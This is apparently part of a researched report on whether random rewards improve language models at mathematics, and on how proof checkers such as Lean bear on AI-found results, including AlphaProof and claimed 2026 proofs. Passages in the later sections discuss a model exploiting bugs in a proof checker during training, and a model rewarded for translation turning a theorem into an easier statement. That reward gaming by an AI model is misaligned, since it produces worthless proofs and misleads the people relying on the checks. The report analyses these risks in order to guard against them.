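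Their evidence that Qwen can retrieve stored answers is good, but their criterion for a leaked question is loose. They count any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it got right by writing code or formatting its answer properly. They also treat Minerva as leaked, although Wu and colleagues found almost no completions there. On LiveMathBench, they saw a small gain on the same questions whichever reward they used, and they attribute it to format and existing ability.

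### Learning the answer format

Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from a low starting score. The researchers had wrapped each question in Qwen's chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Base models, unlike chat models, aren't trained on these markers. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 percent with the template and 72.2 percent without it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original study, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points.

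| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Score |
|---|---|
| Default prompt, no training | 49.4 |
| Solutions forced to open with Python, no training | 64.4 |
| Irrelevant prompt, no training | About 69 |
| Random reward | 70.8 |
| No chat template, no training | 72.2 |
| True reward | 78.5 |

Training on the random reward therefore helped no more than removing the template would have. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had understated the starting models' scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model under a standard evaluation. A fair comparison gives both models the better prompt, since it could also raise the trained model's score.

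### Random rewards on new problems

Mao and colleagues' results suggest that leaks do not explain all the gains. They trained saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model could not have memorised. Shortly after the start of mid-training (a late stage of pretraining on selected, task-focused text), the random reward raised the average score by 26.8 points from 13.5 percent.

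The gain was not reliable, though. Four of the eight runs produced most of it. Across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

In another experiment, random tokens replaced the text of each question, but the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning remained. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23 percent. The training contained no mathematics problems, so the best run must have improved by making better use of skills the model already had, perhaps including the answer format. Picking the best run by its test score also uses information about the answers, as choosing a checkpoint does, so the average over runs is a cleaner measure.

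One experiment trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, to separate the effect of the model from that of its answers. When both trained on responses written by the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The gain therefore depends on the model's state before training as well as on the quality of the responses.

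### Controls for a self-training loop

The same three sources could account for gains in self-training loops. Many of the loops in this report started from Qwen models, and the 15-round experiments measured accuracy on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes. A loop might help Qwen3-4B-Base recall some of those questions. Absolute Zero Reasoner also penalises badly formatted answers, so it rewards format as well as results checked by the interpreter. Its gains on Llama make it unlikely that leaked questions in Qwen's training data are the only cause. Loops that start from random weights avoid the problem entirely, but for most systems only further controls can show whether these sources explain the gains.

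| Control | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward | Whether the gain needed information from the reward | A single lucky run can look like a gain |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Whether the model had seen the test | New questions may also be harder |
| Several model families | Whether the gain depends on one model's habits | Different families may share training text |
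| Better prompt for the starting model | Whether training taught the answer format | The trained model may need the better prompt too |
| More samples from the starting model | Whether the model could already find the answers | Picking the best sample requires an answer key |

The last control needs care, because a model that solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts will solve it at least once in 16 attempts about 81 percent of the time. Without an answer key, a user wouldn't know which attempt was right, so the most frequent answer among the 16 is a fairer baseline for what the user could get without training.

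Replacing the reward takes more care in a loop than in ordinary training, because the verifier often influences several steps. If a coin toss replaced the solver's reward in the Python loop, the interpreter would still reject invalid tasks, and the proposer's reward would still depend on how often the solver was right. Experimenters could randomise the solver's and proposer's rewards separately, then together, to find out which matters. Zhao and colleagues did not run this control in the ablations described earlier.

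In *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, Gao (2026) warns against crediting the verifier with the whole difference between the true-reward and random-reward scores. Some of that difference may come from making the model more consistent, which a majority vote can do without a verifier. Gao compares four conditions: no training, a random reward, a majority-vote reward and the true reward. Applied to the MATH-500 gains above, this comparison attributes 21.4 points to training with random rewards, another 5.7 to the majority vote and 2.0 to the true answers.

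Gao tested the method mainly in a simulation in which each problem has a set probability that the model's most common answer is correct. At 80 percent, the majority vote added 11.6 points and the true reward added another 0.7. At 35 percent, the vote lowered the score by 5.3 points and the true reward then added 34.8. Random rewards changed almost nothing in the simulation, so it lacks whatever produced the 21.4-point gain in real GRPO training. The simulation is more useful for showing when majority votes can replace a verifier, as they do in R-Zero.

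### What a correct reward still adds

Random and correct rewards can both lift a model to the level its existing skills allow. If reaching that level accounts for most of the possible gain on a benchmark, the correct reward has little room to do more. Correct rewards may therefore still be useful even when a random reward recovers most of a gain on MATH-500.

Correct rewards and uninformative ones have different effects where the model can't rely on its existing habits. On RandomCalculation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 samples from the starting model, so training did more than select from answers the model could easily produce. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not do so even with correct rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward also raised scores when it rewarded only solutions without code. When code was allowed, the share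 of solutions with code under the true reward first rose, then fell as the model became better at reasoning in words. That share stayed high under the random, incorrect and format rewards.

Mao and colleagues found the largest difference between random and correct rewards. At the end of ordinary pretraining, before mid-training, OLMo-2-7B solved 2.5 percent of the new arithmetic problems. Random rewards raised that by 4.3 percentage points on average, and correct rewards raised it by 79.5. The correct reward can't have created all of that ability by itself, since it added only 0.4 points to a much earlier checkpoint.

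## Proof checkers and new mathematical results

Developers can reward a model correctly only if they have a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this even for theorems that nobody has proved before, so a model trained with a checker could keep finding correct proofs long after people could no longer grade them.

### Schaul's imagined system

In 2024, Schaul built a thought experiment on this idea in which the goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. If the conjecture holds, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known estimate.

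Schaul's closed system contains the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, an initially empty store for lemmas (intermediate results), and an agent that reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection, and it can add its own statements to the store. Schaul expects it to break theorems into parts, write increasingly reusable lemmas, and prove a growing share of the collection. In his example, the agent eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer, who was waiting only for that proof, stops the system.

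The agent earns a reward only for proving statements in the collection, so it gains nothing by filling the store with padded trivial statements like Minimo's longest group-theory conjecture. But the collection needs easier statements as well as hard ones, because the agent learns nothing from tasks it always fails. A person or an earlier process has to choose those statements.

### The proof of November 2026

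On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

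*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, which describes a collaboration. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. The argument derives from one Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis.

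The table compares this work with Schaul's system.

| Schaul's system | The 2026 proof |
|---|---|
| An agent that writes statements and proofs | Claude, with Alpöge guiding it |
| A proof checker | Lean |
| A collection of theorems and conjectures | One main target; any collection used in training is undisclosed |
| A reward for each new verified proof | Undisclosed |
| A growing store of lemmas | The released library has 175,187 files; whether Claude trained on its own lemmas is undisclosed |
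| No outside input while it runs | Absent, since Alpöge steered the search and OpenAI's result was its starting point |

The public accounts also leave open whether Claude's weights changed between October and November. A model can search for a proof, write it down and check it without further training. So although the outcome matches Schaul's, nothing public shows that a loop like his produced it.

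Claude's earlier work on the zeta function also began with a person, the engineer Jarred Sumner. An August 2026 paper that lists Claude as its author (Claude, 2026) credits him with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, including Alpöge, then studied the result, while another employee worked with Claude to produce a Lean version.

### A checker inside the training loop

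AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in November 2025, is a better-documented example of training against a checker. Its network first trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate some 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean.

Its practice problems came from people too. The researchers gathered about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translate them into Lean. It wrote many versions of each problem, about 80 million formal statements in total.

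Many of these translations were probably wrong, but AlphaProof can still learn from a wrong translation because it tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. Suppose the translator turns Fermat's Last Theorem into the statement that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n\ge 3$, without excluding zero. This statement is false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. AlphaProof can disprove it and learn from the disproof, though it learns nothing about Fermat's theorem.

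Proving a theorem in AlphaProof works like a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a short command to Lean. To prove that the sum of two even numbers $a$ and $b$ is even, the first tactic unpacks the definition of "even", which gives $a=k+k$ and $b=m+m$. The goal is then to find a number that gives $a+b$ when added to itself. The second tactic supplies $k+m$, and the third runs an algebra routine that confirms the equation. Lean then reports that nothing remains to be proved. If the network had supplied $k$ instead, Lean would have accepted the move but left the equation $a+b=k+k$, which is false unless $m$ is zero.

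Each tactic subtracts one point, so this proof scores −3, and the same proof with two unnecessary steps added would score −5. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. For example, a proof by induction that uses one tactic to start the induction, one for the base case and four for the general step scores $-(1+4)=-5$.

The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more it will take to finish, and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's uses these to decide what to try next. When the search finds a complete proof or disproof, the network trains on it. It becomes more likely to suggest the tactics that worked and better at estimating how many remain. Over many rounds, it becomes able to prove or disprove harder statements from the collection.

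Ordinary practice isn't enough for the hardest problems, because every attempt fails. DeepMind therefore let AlphaProof train on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. A language model generates many of these, including special cases, weaker and stronger versions, and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof proves some of the easier variants and trains its network on those proofs. It then tries harder variants, and returns to the original problem with a network adapted to that narrow area of mathematics.

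AlphaProof used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. People translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three, some after days of computing, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved one. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

The system's external inputs were these:

- code and mathematical text for pretraining
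- the proofs in Mathlib, which supplied both examples to imitate and theorems to cite
- about a million problems that people had written, and the Gemini model that translated them
- Lean and its axioms
- the search method, the cost of one point per tactic and the scheme for generating variants, all of which the designers chose
- the contest problems, in a hand-made translation.

Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs, but what AlphaProof practised depended on the problems. AlphaProof got much further than Minimo, but this could be due to its problems, pretraining, size or search, and comparing the two systems doesn't show which of these mattered.

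AlphaProof's main training, like the Python loop, could count as closed under Schaul's definition, but not under those of Li and colleagues or Zenil and colleagues. Even under Schaul's definition, AlphaProof's loop opened when it received the contest problems.

### Checking a finished proof

Sometimes a proof is checked only after the search for it has ended. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a linear way. Rotating ordinary space about an axis, for instance, maps the axis onto itself. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that does not, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument.

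*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outside auditors rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and ran it through three checkers written in different programming languages, all of which accepted it. The auditors also checked that the proof had no gaps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. These results are a reason to believe the theorem, but they don't show whether a checker supplied rewards when Anthropic trained the model.

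The same applies to the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release, on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's statement.
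4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

The Riemann proof was run through several checkers because a checker is itself a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that people began to worry an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless asked to. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, and Breitner wrote one of them.

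A bug in a proof checker is more dangerous during training than in a final check. If a finished proof relies on a bug in one checker, another checker will probably reject it. In training, every proof that exploits the bug earns a reward, so the model exploits it more often, and its success rate on the training problems rises as its proofs become worthless. Testing a sample of the accepted proofs with other checkers would expose this.

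The two uses of a checker can also happen in sequence. Anyone can now add the Riemann proof to a later model's training data. The proof would be outside information for that model, even though another model helped find it.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has been formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, gives the example of a version of the theorem that doesn't exclude zero. It looks right at a glance, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

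Buzzard also looked at 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily be misled.

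Some statements are hard to check because their definitions are long. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Buzzard argues that the best evidence that they are right is that Lean accepts the proof. An error in the definition of one of the listed groups would probably leave a real group off the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. This argument doesn't apply to every theorem, because a mistaken definition can also make a statement easier to prove.

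For the invariant subspace problem, the auditors had to check that the Lean statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a wider class in which vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles between them. A valid Lean proof about a Banach space would have passed the same checkers but would not have settled the open problem.

Checking a formal proof in Lean also doesn't confirm the written proof it was translated from. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with its Lean version and finds that the two do not correspond. An AI translator that only has to produce something Lean accepts can change the argument. The mismatch doesn't invalidate the formal theorem. The paper also proves that faithfully translating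 mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, but a competent reader can still compare one short statement with its translation.

In self-training loops that write their own problems, a model rewarded for both translating a theorem and proving it can earn the reward by translating the theorem into an easier statement. AlphaProof avoids this problem because its prover works on statements that are already fixed.

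People also supplied the question. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presents a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, written for Mathlib before anyone had a proof. Mathematicians had decided, over more than a century, that the hypothesis was worth proving. Lean can't make that judgment, because it would accept a correct proof of the hypothesis in the same way that it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

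### Solving a problem and understanding it

The choice of questions was already in dispute before the Riemann proof. Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) is a declaration that Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued on 11 September. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026), they regard solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding. Famous problems serve as landmarks because solving them has usually required new ideas, which mathematicians then simplify and teach. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

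Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even about what counts as a valid proof. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians may likewise have to interpret AI proofs in groups, which Nguyen doesn't necessarily see as a fault.

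The Korean academics interviewed in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) mostly sided with the declaration. One mathematician complained about papers whose authors had used a language model to solve a small problem without understanding the mathematics. Another scholar warned against reading the declaration as a case for keeping AI out of research, and accepted its use provided that people check, interpret and take responsibility for the results.

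The Riemann proof gives each side some support. When Alpöge released it, the Lean code was the only complete version, and he said he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, began a guide for human readers within a day. Its 265-page second version still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. People did work to understand the proof, with help from AI, but their understanding came after the solution and was still incomplete.

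The dispute also affects Schaul's point that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of giving a closed system good feedback, because a checker can verify proofs. This holds if the observer only wants to know whether a proof exists, but a reward for verified proofs can diverge from the goal of an observer who wants understanding, since a 17-million-line proof gets the same reward as an illuminating one. AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic favours short proofs, but a single tactic can hide a long automatic calculation, and a short proof can still be unclear.

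### What kind of knowledge the results are

These results follow from axioms that mathematicians had long accepted, so they are not new facts about the world, but reaching them took a great deal of computation. The gains are stored in different places. AlphaProof trained on its own proofs, which changed its weights and made it better at proving other statements. If Claude's weights stayed the same during the work on the Riemann hypothesis, the new knowledge is in the Lean library, and a fresh copy of the model would have to read the library to use it.

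The results differ most in how new they are to humanity. The Riemann hypothesis and the Hilbert-space counterexample are new theorems. The people who set the olympiad problems already knew the answers. An Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but as Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains, it followed a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. The formal proof was new, but the theorem and the main argument were not.

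A model that finds a new theorem was not necessarily trained in a closed loop. Mathematicians who learned from textbooks and lectures prove new theorems, and a model trained entirely on human writing could too. The Riemann proof relies heavily on such writing. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, said it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Minimo, which started from axioms and random weights, came much closer to a closed loop, but the theorems in its tests were already known.
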